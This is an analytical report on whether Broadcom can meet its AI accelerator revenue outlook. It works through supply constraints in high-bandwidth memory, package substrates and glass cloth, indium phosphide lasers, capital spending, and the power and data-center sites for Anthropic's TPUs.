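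A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the accelerator has to read the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, from memory. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters per token, each stored in one byte. Google says its Ironwood chip can read about 7.4 terabytes per second and perform up to 4.6 quadrillion operations per second. Reading the parameters would take about 14 milliseconds, while the arithmetic would take only about 0.04 milliseconds. With one user, the processor would spend more than 99% of its time waiting for memory.

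Operators reduce this waste by serving many users at once, because the accelerator can use each reading of the parameters for all of them. In this example, it would take about 300 users to keep the processor fully busy. But the accelerator also has to store data about each user's conversation, and this data grows with the conversation. If it is 1 gigabyte per user, Ironwood's 192 gigabytes can hold the model and 92 conversations. The TPU 8i has 288 gigabytes, enough for the model and 188 conversations. Real systems split large models across many chips, but extra memory still lets them serve more users at once.

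### Why a stack is hard to make

An HBM stack usually has 8 or 12 memory dies on top of a base die, which controls the data moving in and out. Thousands of copper-filled holes, called through-silicon vias, run vertically through the dies and connect them. They give the stack more than a thousand data connections, compared with 64 in an ordinary memory module.

The industry standard for HBM4, the newest generation, limits a stack to 775 micrometers in height, about the thickness of a single unprocessed wafer. To fit 12 memory dies and a base die into that space, manufacturers grind each memory die down to a few dozen micrometers, thinner than most human hairs. Dies this thin bend and crack easily. Manufacturers also have to align the connections on every layer, bond them, and fill the gaps without trapping air. The stack is hard to cool because heat from the lower dies has to pass through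 the ones above.

The yield of a memory stack falls with each added layer. If each layer has a 99% chance of bonding correctly, 92% of 8-layer stacks will work, but only 89% of 12-layer stacks. At 98% per layer, the figures are 85% and 78%. Manufacturers test the dies before stacking them, but one bad bond can still ruin a stack of 12 good dies.

SK hynix told analysts on 28 October 2026 that its HBM4 yield had beaten the plan and that it had raised its target (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*). Higher yields are the quickest way to increase supply, because they require no new factory.

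### How much HBM the forecast requires

The table below uses the earlier estimates of how many accelerators $115 billion of AI revenue represents. It shows how much memory they would need if every XPU had as much as an Ironwood, or as much as a TPU 8i. The higher amount, for the 8i, is the better guide because most of the TPUs that Broadcom ships in fiscal 2027 will be that chip.

World output is harder to estimate. In 2025, TrendForce forecast that the industry would ship more than 30 billion gigabits of HBM in 2026, or about 3.75 billion gigabytes. According to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), SK hynix expects the overall DRAM market to grow by around 25% in 2027 and spending by the big cloud companies to grow by more than 60%. If HBM output grows at a rate between those two, it will reach 4.7 to 6 billion gigabytes in 2027.

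| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in fiscal 2027 | 3.6 million | 5.5 million | 9.2 million |
| HBM at 192 GB each | 0.69 billion GB | 1.06 billion GB | 1.77 billion GB |
| Share of world output | 12–15% | 18–23% | 29–38% |
| HBM at 288 GB each | 1.04 billion GB | 1.58 billion GB | 2.65 billion GB |
| Share of world output | 17–22% | 26–34% | 44–57% |

In the middle case, Broadcom would need between a quarter and a third of the world's HBM, compared with 15% to 19% of advanced packaging and 10% to 12% of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers. The high case looks unrealistic, because Nvidia buys more HBM than anyone else and AMD needs a growing amount. The original $100 billion forecast would again require 13% less.

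These shares may be too high, because TrendForce's forecast is more than a year old and forecasts of packaging capacity from the same period turned out to be much too low. But HBM still seems scarcer than packaging capacity. The industry may be able to process about 2.4 million packaging wafers for fiscal 2027. At 12 to 16 accelerators per wafer and 288 gigabytes per accelerator, those wafers would need 8 billion to 11 billion gigabytes of HBM, well above the estimated output. The gap is probably smaller than that, because some packages contain less memory or none.

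HBM is also the most expensive part of an XPU. At $500 per stack, close to prices the Korean press reported in late 2025, eight stacks cost $4,000. Broadcom would spend $22 billion on HBM in the middle case, but only $5 billion to $6.5 billion on processor wafers.

### What the memory makers have sold

All three makers described a severe shortage when they reported their latest results. The SK hynix column draws on 권 and 박 and on Nam's *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026). Samsung's figures come from 권's *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (2026), and Micron's come from Wallstreetcn's account of Micron's 30 September call.

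| | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM for 2027 | Volumes and prices agreed with main customers | Sold out | Most of it under contract |
| Long-term memory contracts | 14 customers | 10 customers, with 10 more in talks | 26 agreements |
| Share of output under contract | More than half for 2027 and 2028 | Aiming for 60% to 70% in 2030 | More than 75% for 2027 |
| Expected length of the shortage | Through 2030 | Into 2028 | No end in sight |
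| Profit margin in the latest quarter | 80% (operating) | 72% (operating, chip division) | 87% (gross) |

Memory makers' profits support their claim that supply is short, though they benefit when customers believe it. DRAM makers have lost money in past gluts, and margins this high are possible only when buyers have few alternatives. SK hynix said that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. That figure probably overstates real demand, because buyers who expect a shortage often ask for more than they need.

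SK hynix claimed that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029, counting both signed contracts and demand still under negotiation. The signed contracts may cover little more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. A buyer without a contract might therefore still get some memory for 2028, but it would be competing with customers already in talks.

#### The terms of the contracts

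Micron has disclosed the most about its terms. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Micron had signed 16 five-year take-or-pay contracts, which set a price floor and also a ceiling close to the market price at the time. Customers had promised $22 billion in deposits and letters of credit, which they would lose if they abandoned the contracts. By September, Micron had 26 agreements and $32 billion of such commitments, mostly in cash. These commitments equaled about a fifth of the roughly $150 billion it expected from the contracts.

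SK hynix's contracts usually last five years and include deposits and an agreed price range. Some of its customers have asked for longer terms. In November, an interviewer asked Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, what would happen if demand for AI chips fell in 2029 and customers wanted to cancel. He replied that he didn't think they could get out of the contracts, according to *마이크론 CEO "2027년 물량 75% 판매"…엔비디아와 협력 지속* (권, 2026).

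Under Micron's usual terms, $22 billion of HBM would have required a deposit of one-fifth, or $4.4 billion. Broadcom's prepayments in May were probably too small to include a deposit that large, so either its suppliers did not ask for one or its customers paid it.

#### Whether Broadcom is among the buyers

The three companies said how many long-term contracts they have but did not name Broadcom or Google in any of them. Fortune reported that four of Micron's first 16 customers were large cloud companies, which could include Google. SK hynix's 14 customers also include large cloud companies. So no public contract confirms Tan's claim about HBM.

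The timing of HBM negotiations casts some doubt on the March version of Tan's claim. SK hynix had finished negotiating 2026 supply with major customers by October 2025 (The Korea Times, 2025, *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand*). A year later, it announced that it had agreed on volumes and prices for 2027 (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*). If Broadcom followed the same yearly schedule, it had probably not settled the price of its 2027 HBM when Tan spoke in March 2026, and the 2028 price would have been even less certain. Broadcom could still have reserved a volume and left the price for later.

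By September, those annual talks were probably complete or nearly complete, which made Tan's claim about fiscal 2027 more credible than in March. But the makers have so little unsold HBM that Broadcom will struggle to get more if its customers raise their orders. Samsung said major customers were still asking for more HBM after it had sold its entire 2027 output.

### Competition with ordinary memory

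SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM from the same kind of wafers they use for server, laptop and phone memory. HBM dies are larger than ordinary DRAM dies of the same capacity, partly because of the vertical connections, and stacking ruins some of them. Micron said in 2024 that a gigabyte of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, took about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM.

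At that ratio, the 1.58 billion gigabytes of HBM in the middle case would use as many wafers as about 4.7 billion gigabytes of ordinary memory. That much ordinary memory would be enough for almost 300 million laptops with 16 gigabytes each, more than people buy worldwide in a year.

For several years, HBM was more profitable than general-purpose memory, so memory makers gave it priority. SK hynix acknowledged in October 2025 that this was limiting the supply of general-purpose memory. The price of general-purpose memory then rose so much that it became more profitable than HBM. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*, Micron's consumer and PC division was the company's only division to ship less memory that quarter.

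Because ordinary memory is now so profitable, HBM buyers have to pay more to keep their share of the wafers. Micron said its 2027 HBM contracts had sharply higher prices, which narrowed the gap in margins between HBM and ordinary memory. SK hynix expects its own gap to narrow too. Even so, Micron wants its share of the HBM market to match its share of the whole DRAM market, according to 杨 in *手握千亿美元保底长单！美光CEO：内存已成AI时代战略资产，机器人或催生下一个超级周期*. Samsung set the same target for the second half of 2026 and believes it has already reached it. Neither Micron nor Samsung plans to supply as much HBM as its factories could make.

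#### New plants and shorter stacks

A memory maker needs about six months to turn a blank wafer into a tested HBM stack. TSMC and other firms have to package the last XPUs of fiscal 2027 by about August 2027, so the memory makers must start the wafers for their HBM stacks by about February. A factory that opens after that cannot add to the HBM supply for fiscal 2027 XPUs.

SK hynix's M15X plant is the most useful addition, because the company expects it to reach full capacity by the end of 2026. SK hynix will also increase production at its first Yongin factory during 2027, probably too late to add much. MarketBeat (2025) reported that Micron's new Idaho factory will produce its first wafers in mid-2027. In *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks*, Micron (2025) said its new assembly plant in Singapore would contribute to HBM supply from 2027. That plant can stack and test more dies,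 but it doesn't produce wafers.

Larger investments may also add less memory than buyers expect. SK hynix told analysts that "more fabs" would not necessarily mean more supply, because advanced products take more production steps and each new process adds less capacity per wafer than the last. Samsung expects its next two generations of HBM to have larger dies and more layers of metal wiring, which will further limit output.

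SK hynix said some customers were considering a switch from 12-layer stacks of HBM4 to 8-layer stacks of its successor, HBM4E, so that they could build more accelerators from the same supply. If each die holds 4 gigabytes instead of 3, the shorter stack holds 32 gigabytes instead of 36, a loss of only 11%.

Broadcom probably couldn't use HBM4E in an existing XPU without redesigning it. It could ask for 8-layer stacks of the current dies, which would reduce a 288-gigabyte accelerator to 192 gigabytes. The same amount of memory would be enough for 50% more accelerators, but in the earlier example each one could serve only half as many users. Broadcom might reach its revenue target this way if customers accepted the weaker chip.

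### Who buys the memory

Broadcom sells its XPUs with HBM inside. CRN reported after the September call that the company "doesn't supply memory to customers," but the transcript shows that Tan was talking about a different kind of memory.

Near the end of the call, Jim Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked about supply constraints, including memory. In StatementDog's transcript, Tan first mentioned HBM and then "the system memory that goes into AI servers," which he said Broadcom doesn't necessarily supply and its customers "have to secure too." System memory is the ordinary DRAM connected to a server's general-purpose processor. CRN's sentence is accurate for system memory but misleading about HBM.

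Amie Thuener's remarks on the same call support this reading. She said that XPUs "with their increasing memory content" were reducing Broadcom's gross margin, which could not happen if customers supplied the HBM themselves.

### How a shortage of system memory could leave XPUs idle

An accelerator cannot run without a server, whose general-purpose processor loads the model, prepares the data and handles requests from users. That processor needs its own system memory. Google's cloud documentation lists 960 gigabytes of system memory for a machine with four Ironwood chips, or 240 gigabytes per chip. At that ratio, the 5.5 million accelerators in the middle case would need 1.3 billion gigabytes of system memory, nearly as much as their HBM.

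If Broadcom's customers could get only 90% of that amount, they could finish the servers for about 5 million accelerators, but another 550,000, worth more than $8 billion, would sit in storage. Customers with idle chips would have good reason to delay their next orders, as they would if a building were late.

Customers can cope by putting less memory in each server, though some work would then run more slowly, or by delaying the replacement of older servers that run their other services. Google buys memory for a huge number of servers and is more likely to have long-term contracts than a younger company such as Anthropic. SK hynix also expected its DRAM shipments to grow by around 25% in the last quarter of 2026, which should provide some relief.

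Broadcom can make this problem slightly worse by securing HBM. Memory makers cannot use the same wafers for both HBM and system memory, and Broadcom's customers need both.

### More revenue without more computing power

Between the May and August quarters, the gross margin of Broadcom's semiconductor business fell from about 70% to about 67%, while XPUs grew from about 43% of its revenue to 59%. If the change in product mix explains the whole decline, XPUs have a gross margin of roughly 59%, compared with 78% for Broadcom's other chips. Rounding differences would change these two estimates by several points.

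In the middle case, the average XPU sells for about $15,300. At a 59% margin, it costs Broadcom about $6,300 to make and earns a gross profit of $9,000. The $4,000 of HBM would then be nearly two-thirds of the cost.

The table shows the effect if the price of HBM rises by 50%, Broadcom passes on the increase without adding profit, and the number of XPUs stays the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
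| HBM in each XPU | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Price of an XPU | $15,300 | $17,300 |
| Gross profit per XPU | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Gross margin on an XPU | 59% | 52% |
| Revenue from 5.5 million XPUs | $84 billion | $95 billion |

Broadcom would report $11 billion more revenue without shipping more chips. Its gross profit would stay the same in dollars, so its gross margin would fall. This partly explains why Tan told analysts in September to focus on operating margin instead of gross margin, though operating margin would also fall unless Broadcom's other costs grew more slowly than its revenue.

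If Broadcom could not pass on the increase, it would lose $11 billion of gross profit. Its customers appear to bear most of this risk, because Broadcom has said it passes memory costs on to them. However, a customer with a fixed budget could respond by buying fewer accelerators.

Adding memory to each chip raises Broadcom's revenue and lowers its margin, as a higher price for the same memory does, but it also gives the customer a chip that can serve more users. At $500 for a 36-gigabyte stack, the additional 96 gigabytes in a TPU 8i cost about $1,300.

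Tan did not say what memory prices he assumed for the $115 billion outlook. Memory prices were rising between March and September, so part of the increase from his original forecast could reflect more expensive HBM. If the outlook already includes the 50% price rise in the example, the $84 billion of XPU revenue corresponds to 4.9 million accelerators instead of 5.5 million. Broadcom would then need about 12% fewer wafers, packages and memory stacks to reach its target, and its customers would get about 12% less computing power.

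## Substrates, glass cloth and lasers

After TSMC joins the processor dies to their memory, the module needs a substrate to connect it to a circuit board. In March, Tan included substrates among the components that Broadcom had "fully secured." In September, he said that problems with them were leading Broadcom to build its own capacity. Broadcom also makes many of its own lasers, so its factories matter more for substrates and lasers than for wafers or memory.

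### How manufacturers build a substrate

A substrate starts as a core, a stiff board of resin and glass cloth with copper on both faces. The manufacturer drills holes through the core, lines them with copper to connect the two faces, and etches the surface copper into wires. It then presses a sheet of insulating film onto each side, burns tiny holes in the film with a laser, and plates copper on top to form another layer of wiring. Copper in the holes connects this layer to the one below. The manufacturer adds more layers this way until there is enough wiring for every signal and for the power supply.

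Large chips need many layers because they have many connections. TechInsights' *Broadcom BCM88920 StrataDNX™ Ramon3 51.2Tb/s Fabric Element BGA Exploratory Packaging Report* counts more than 9,000 connections on the package of a single networking chip.

Bigger substrates also reduce a factory's output. Suppose it makes them on square panels with 490 millimeters of usable width. A panel holds 36 substrates that are 80 millimeters wide, and if 90% of them work, about 32 are good. At a width of 95 millimeters, the panel holds only 25. With the same density of defects, about 86% of those work, which leaves 21 or 22. If the larger design also has 20 layers instead of 16, each panel needs 25% more processing. The factory would then finish only about half as many good substrates with the same machines.

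### Why a large package warps

Silicon expands by about 3 parts per million for each degree Celsius, while an ordinary substrate expands by around 15. The solder between them hardens at over 200 degrees, and as the package cools, the substrate would shrink much more than the silicon if the solder didn't hold them together.

The mismatch at the edge of the module is the difference in expansion per degree multiplied by the drop in temperature and the distance from the center. For a module 53 millimeters wide that cools by 200 degrees, it is 0.000012 × 200 × 26.5, or about 0.064 millimeters. The solder bumps are only about 0.1 millimeters wide. Because they hold the two parts together, the package bends, and some bumps may crack.

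Larger packages bend more. A gently curved package with curvature κ and width L rises or dips by about κL²/8, so one twice as wide with the same curvature does so by four times as much. Some of the solder balls underneath may then fail to touch the circuit board.

T-glass expands by about 3 parts per million, roughly half as much as ordinary glass fiber, and is stiffer. Inside the core, it limits the expansion of the resin around it. If it lowers the substrate's expansion from 15 parts per million to 7, the mismatch at the edge of the module falls by two-thirds, to about 0.021 millimeters.

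### The makers of the cloth, the film and the substrates

The Japanese company Nittobo makes T-glass as both yarn and cloth, according to a company profile by Envalith. In November 2025, Taiwan's substrate makers expected supply to fall 10% to 20% short of demand in 2026, and their customers were seeking long-term contracts, DIGITIMES reported.

Nittobo is expanding, but more slowly than Broadcom. It plans to triple its T-glass capacity between the year that ended in March 2026 and the year ending in March 2029, according to TrendForce's *Nittobo Raises FY2027 Net Profit Forecast by JPY 3B*. Nittobo's president, Hisanobu Hayashi, said in August that "even this expansion will not be enough." At a steady 44% a year, capacity would slightly more than double in two years, while Broadcom expects its AI revenue to quadruple between fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2028.

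New furnaces and looms will arrive in steps. Nittobo is spending ¥15 billion ($96 million) at its Fukushima base, where TrendForce expects new facilities to open in 2027. Nan Ya Plastics of Taiwan will weave 20% of Nittobo's specialty cloth by 2027, according to TrendForce's *Nittobo Expands Glass-Fiber Output with Nan Ya* (2025). That will free some of Nittobo's looms, but more cloth also requires more yarn.

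Other companies make similar cloth. Taiwan Glass is investing another NT$2 billion (roughly $65 million) in 2026 in cloth with low expansion or good electrical properties. Its chairman, Lin Bo-feng, expects the shortage to last until the end of 2027, according to Central News Agency's *Taiwan Glass to Expand High-End Fiberglass Fabric Capacity* (2026). If he is right, the shortage will outlast Broadcom's 2027 fiscal year.

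The insulating film has even fewer sources. Nearly all high-end substrates use a film from Ajinomoto, a Japanese company. In September 2025, DIGITIMES called Ajinomoto's position a monopoly and reported that Hanwha E-ssential, a South Korean company, planned to launch a competing film in 2026. Substrate makers would have to test a new film in each design before relying on it.

Ibiden, one of the largest makers of finished substrates, plans to invest about ¥500 billion (roughly $3.3 billion) in its electronics business over three years, according to I-Connect007's *Ibiden Approves ¥500 Billion Electronics Investment* (2026). Japan IR reports that the new lines will start in stages from Ibiden's fiscal 2027, which begins in April 2027. TSMC and its partners need the last substrates for Broadcom's fiscal 2027 by about August, so the new lines will have little time to contribute.

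#### Whether Broadcom has its glass

Tan told analysts in March that Broadcom had secured its supply of T-glass early. No supplier has publicly confirmed this. TrendForce reported that an executive at a circuit board manufacturer had told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had booked most of Nittobo's premium cloth for 2026. Google's share may include cloth for TPUs, but the executive did not mention Broadcom, OpenAI or Meta.

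Broadcom may not need a contract with Nittobo, because glass cloth normally goes to a company that makes the core material and then to a substrate maker. Broadcom could have arranged for those companies to set some aside for it.

The small purchase commitments that Broadcom reported in February don't disprove Tan's claim either, because the cloth is cheap. Nittobo expects its electronic materials division to have sales of ¥77.8 billion (about $500 million) this fiscal year. The $12 million that Broadcom had committed for fiscal 2027 would buy about 2% of that. Even the division's entire output would cost less than 1% of the $84 billion that Broadcom might earn from XPUs.

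Nittobo said in August that it had largely finished raising T-glass prices and planned no further increases. Because the cloth is scarce, Nittobo has to choose among its customers. Money alone is therefore unlikely to decide who gets the cloth, and reserving early helps a buyer more than being willing to pay more.

### The plant in Singapore

Tan said in September that Broadcom was building its Singapore substrate plant with partners, whom he did not name. He expects the plant to address "a key part" of the bottleneck from fiscal 2027.

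Braun's *Advanced Packaging* links Tan's remark to a Singapore factory owned by a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toppan. Broadcom is Toppan's largest customer for this type of substrate. Toppan began construction in March 2024 and planned to make substrates for network switches and AI chips there by the end of 2026, according to *AST breaks ground on Singapore facility to produce high-end substrates* (2024), a release from Singapore's Economic Development Board. Evertiq's *Toppan boosts FC-BGA substrate production for AI chips* (2025) still gave late 2026 as the starting date. This fits Tan's timing, since Broadcom's fiscal 2027 began on 2 November 2026.

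Tan's descriptions make the identification less certain. In December 2025, he said Broadcom's Singapore facility was for advanced packaging, according to StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. He may have been using "packaging" loosely to include substrates, or referring to another project. Broadcom is also planning a Singapore joint venture with Powertech, a Taiwanese packaging company that will invest $400 million in it. *Powertech plans joint venture with Broadcom in Singapore* (Chung and Huang, 2026) reported in July that the venture still needed government approval.

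TrendForce's *Powertech Bets NT$70B on World's First Panel-Level AI Chip Packaging in 2027* (2026) says the Powertech venture will start around 2028, so it cannot be the plant that Tan expects to help in fiscal 2027. Powertech also plans to package AI chips in Taiwan from 2027, and Broadcom has reportedly booked some of that capacity. Those packages will still need a conventional substrate, so they will not ease the substrate shortage.

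#### What the plant can contribute

A substrate plant that opens at the end of 2026 could still add to supply in fiscal 2027, unlike a new wafer or memory factory. The substrate joins the package near the end of production and takes a few months at most to make. But customers usually test samples from a new line for months before they accept large deliveries, and early yields are often low. The plant could supply useful quantities by the summer of 2027 if its start goes well.

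The size of Toppan's Singapore plant is hard to judge. PCD&F's *Toppan Plans Singapore Chip Package Substrate Plant* reports that Toppan planned to spend ¥50 billion at first and up to ¥100 billion in all, and that Broadcom might help pay for later expansion. Toppan expected this plant and its other projects to raise its total substrate capacity by 150% over five years. Broadcom expects its AI revenue to double in one year, so it will need other suppliers too.

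Suppose Broadcom counted on the plant for a tenth of the 5.5 million substrates in the middle case, and none arrived in time. It would ship 550,000 fewer XPUs and lose about $8.4 billion of revenue. Its revenue could still exceed $100 billion, because the September outlook was $15 billion above that level. Falling to $100 billion would take a loss of almost a fifth of the XPUs, assuming that networking sales held up, though switches also need large substrates.

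The plant also adds only manufacturing capacity. It needs the same scarce glass cloth and film as its competitors, so the plant's output could depend on Broadcom's early reservation of T-glass.

#### Secured in March, but still a bottleneck in September

The higher revenue target explains part of the apparent contradiction, since Broadcom could have reserved enough substrates in March for $100 billion of AI chips and needed more by September.

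However, if Braun has identified the right plant, Broadcom was supporting it two years before Tan made his claim, and so must have expected to need the extra capacity. The "fully secured" supply in March therefore probably included substrates from a factory that was still under construction. Tan could reasonably call that supply arranged, but delivery depended on the factory starting production successfully.

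Owning or sharing a plant also leaves Broadcom with more of the risk, because if the production line is late, Broadcom pays for idle machines as well as losing sales.

### Why optical links need indium phosphide

Links between racks are usually optical because copper cables become impractical over longer distances at the speeds AI clusters need. Silicon is a poor material for the lasers in these links. An electron in silicon has to change its momentum to drop to a lower energy level, so it usually releases the energy as heat instead of light. Gallium arsenide and indium phosphide do not have this problem.

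A laser's wavelength depends on the size of the energy drop:

λ ≈ 1.24/E

Here λ is the wavelength in micrometers and E is the energy in electronvolts. Gallium arsenide has an energy drop of 1.42 electronvolts, which gives a wavelength of 0.87 micrometers. Links that use such light usually reach only about 100 meters. Longer links often use 1.31 micrometers, where pulses keep their shape well in fiber. That requires a drop of 0.95 electronvolts, which engineers can get from alloys that grow well on indium phosphide crystals.

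Broadcom makes two main kinds of laser for these links. An electro-absorption modulated laser (EML) has a built-in shutter that turns the light into a signal. A continuous-wave laser shines steadily, and a separate silicon chip adds the signal, so one laser can serve several channels.

A link that carries 1.6 terabits per second typically has eight channels in each direction, so it needs 16 EMLs. If each of the 5.5 million XPUs in the middle case needed one such link, customers would need 88 million EMLs. If they instead used continuous-wave lasers that each serve four channels, they would need 22 million.

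#### Tripling the capacity

Charlie Kawwas said in September that Broadcom was "more than tripling" its laser and indium phosphide capacity year on year, at factories in the United States and Singapore. The company had already expanded this capacity for 2026 and planned further large increases over the next two years. Tan added that demand for lasers was "fast surpassing supply" across the industry.

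Neither man said how many lasers Broadcom makes, and no outside source confirms the increase. Output can also fall short of capacity, because new machines need time to reach good yields and manufacturers have to test lasers for early failures.

Raw material could be another limit. Indium phosphide is brittle, and many laser factories still use wafers of 100 millimeters or less. A 100-millimeter wafer has a ninth the area of the silicon wafers TSMC uses. China, a major source of indium, began requiring export licenses for indium phosphide in February 2025.

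Tan did not include lasers among the components he said were secured in March. A laser shortage would affect Broadcom differently from a substrate shortage, because Broadcom can ship an XPU and record the revenue without lasers. It would lose some networking sales, but the greater danger is that customers could not connect their racks and would delay their next XPU orders.

### What Broadcom is spending

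Capital spending is the best public evidence that Broadcom is expanding its own production. AllMind's *Q4 2025 Broadcom Inc Earnings Call* gives the figure for November 2025, before the increase.

| Quarter ending | Capital spending | Share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $237 million | 1.3% |
| February 2026 | $250 million | 1.3% |
| May 2026 | $231 million | 1.0% |
| August 2026 | $532 million | 1.8% |
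| November 2026 | $1.4 billion (forecast) | 4.0% |

If Broadcom normally spends about $240 million a quarter, it spent almost $1.5 billion more than usual over the last two quarters. This is more than four times the initial cost of Toppan's plant, so Broadcom appears to be doing much more than contributing to that project. It does not report how much goes to substrates and how much to lasers.

Spending rose only after Tan's claim, staying at its usual level through early May, two months after he called substrates fully secured. Broadcom may have ordered the equipment earlier, since buyers often pay for machines when they arrive. But machines that arrived between August and October 2026 must be installed and tested, and will probably add more to supply in fiscal 2028 than in the first half of fiscal 2027. If Broadcom reports much less than $1.4 billion on 9 December, late equipment could be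 one reason.

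## Power and data-center sites

Broadcom's customers have to find electricity and buildings for the XPUs they buy. When Tan said in March that supply was secured, he did not include either, but by September he was treating them as one of the main limits on the forecast. Jim Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked whether land, power and shells were the largest constraint for fiscal 2027. Tan did not rank the constraints, but he said this one "dictates specific timing of when this capacity gets deployed," according to StatementDog's transcript.

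Will Stein of Truist Securities asked how much the outlook allowed for delays at data-center sites. Tan answered that Broadcom checks how much land, power and building space each customer has before accepting its stated demand, and that the outlook reflects those checks. He had based the $230 billion figure for 2028 partly on which sites would be ready that year. Broadcom therefore knows more about these projects than outsiders do, but much of its information comes from customers, who have a reason to appear ready because they are competing for scarce chips.

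Even a finished data center may use another company's chips. Vivek Arya pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI often depend on cloud companies for sites, and asked how Tan could be certain that those sites would use Broadcom's chips. Tan agreed that both rely on other companies' data centers for now, but he expects them to run their own.

### From cleared land to working accelerators

Lake Mariner, on the New York shore of Lake Ontario, is one of the first sites for Anthropic's TPUs. The developer is TeraWulf, a bitcoin mining company that now builds data centers. It leases the buildings to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* (2026) dates each stage from satellite images and company statements.

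Land clearing for the first building began around 11 June 2025. By 2 March 2026, that building had a complete shell and its cooling equipment. The second building had an unfinished shell with 17 cooling units on its roof, and the third was only an outline in the ground. Drone video showed coolers running on the first building on 8 May. Epoch AI concludes that this building was fully operational by the end of May, just under a year after land clearing began.

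The first building provides 42 megawatts of IT power, meaning electricity for the computing equipment alone. The second raises the total to 210 megawatts and the third to 378. TeraWulf expected to power up the second building by the end of September, and in August Epoch AI projected full operation by 31 October. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) lists the building as running from that date, but a program generates these entries from the institute's dataset, so this entry may only repeat the projection. TeraWulf's target for the third building was the end of 2026, and Epoch AI expects full operation three months later.

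The same log lists 125,600 Ironwood TPUs in the first two buildings, which works out to about 1.7 kilowatts of IT power per chip. At that rate, a gigawatt would support roughly 600,000 accelerators, close to the low case in the earlier estimates, and the third building would hold about 100,000 TPUs. If those TPUs, worth roughly $1.5 billion to $2.3 billion, arrived on the original schedule, they would sit idle for three months.

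#### The steps before construction

TeraWulf could build quickly at Lake Mariner partly because the site was once a coal plant and already had heavy transmission lines. On most new sites, the developer first needs permission to build, plus an air permit if it plans to burn a lot of gas. The utility studies whether its network can carry the load and may have to add lines or a substation. Transformers then lower the voltage to a level the buildings can use.

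A developer that cannot wait for the utility can generate its own power with gas turbines or engines if it can get the machines and a gas supply. The table shows how long the main steps take. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives Epoch AI's range for whole sites. The other figures come from the US Clean Air Act, the Virginia utility Dominion Energy, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie and the turbine maker GE Vernova.

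| Step | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Major air permit | Up to 1 year after a complete application | Clean Air Act |
| Grid connection for a very large site | Up to 7 years in Virginia | Dominion Energy, 2024 |
| Large power transformer | About 2.5 years | Wood Mackenzie, mid-2025 |
| Large gas turbine | Order backlog reaching into 2029 | GE Vernova, late 2025 |
| One building, from land clearing to operation | Just under 1 year | Epoch AI, for Lake Mariner |
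| Large site, from construction to operation | Just over 1 year to 3.6 years | GlobeSt |

Developers work on several steps at once, so the opening date depends on the slowest one. They also order transformers before they have a tenant, or buy land that already has a grid connection. That is how a building can go up in a year even when some of its equipment takes more than two years to arrive.

Given these times, new sites can contribute little to the 2028 outlook. A developer that started in December 2026 without a grid connection or transformers probably could not receive XPUs by October 2028 unless it found generators quickly. Even with both, it would need one to three and a half years. Most of the sites needed for the $230 billion must therefore already be under construction.

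### How much electricity 10 gigawatts would use

Drawing ten gigawatts continuously for a year would use 87.6 terawatt-hours of electricity, about 2% of US consumption in 2025. That consumption was about 4,200 terawatt-hours, according to the US Energy Information Administration.

The figure depends on what Tan counts as a gigawatt. According to Epoch AI, cooling and other equipment raise a site's total power 20% to 50% above its IT power, and average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity. The table applies both adjustments.

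| | If the 10 GW includes cooling | If the 10 GW is IT power only |
|---|---|---|
| Total capacity needed | 10 GW | 12–15 GW |
| Average consumption | 6–8 GW | 7.2–12 GW |
| Electricity in a full year | 53–70 TWh | 63–105 TWh |
| Share of US consumption | 1.3–1.7% | 1.5–2.5% |

Customers will use much less than this in 2027 itself, because they will install the hardware gradually. If capacity rose steadily from zero to 10 gigawatts over the year, they would use half as much. Some of the sites may also be outside the United States.

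American power plants could generate this much energy over a year, but delivering enough power to particular places at the hours of highest demand is harder. If data centers need 1.3 times their IT power, the 10 gigawatts of IT power would require 13 gigawatts of capacity, more than New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. Broadcom's customers would have to add almost two-thirds of that total in about a year, while Nvidia's customers are also looking for sites.

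Enough data-center capacity was under construction for this to be possible. At the end of September 2025, the worldwide total was more than 23 gigawatts, about three-quarters of it in the United States, according to *AI data center build advances at full speed* (Arnold, 2026). Much of it should open by the end of 2027. But that total includes ordinary data centers and sites for other companies' chips, and 10 gigawatts would take up more than 40% of it.

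### Where the accelerators for 2027 will go

Google and Meta can put XPUs in their own data centers, and outsiders often can't tell which chips a building contains. More is public about Anthropic's sites because many belong to developers that report to investors. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies five sites that Fluidstack will lease for Anthropic's TPUs.

| Site | Developer | Planned IT power | Progress by autumn 2026 |
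|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner, New York | TeraWulf | 378 MW | First building running, second due in October, third expected in March 2027 |
| Barber Lake, Texas | Cipher | 207 MW | Lease extended |
| Abernathy, Texas | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | Construction loans in place |
| River Bend, Louisiana | Hut 8 | 245 MW | Computing due to start in the second quarter of 2027 |
| Meridian Arc, probably Indiana | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | Construction loans in place |
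| Total | | 1,428 MW | |

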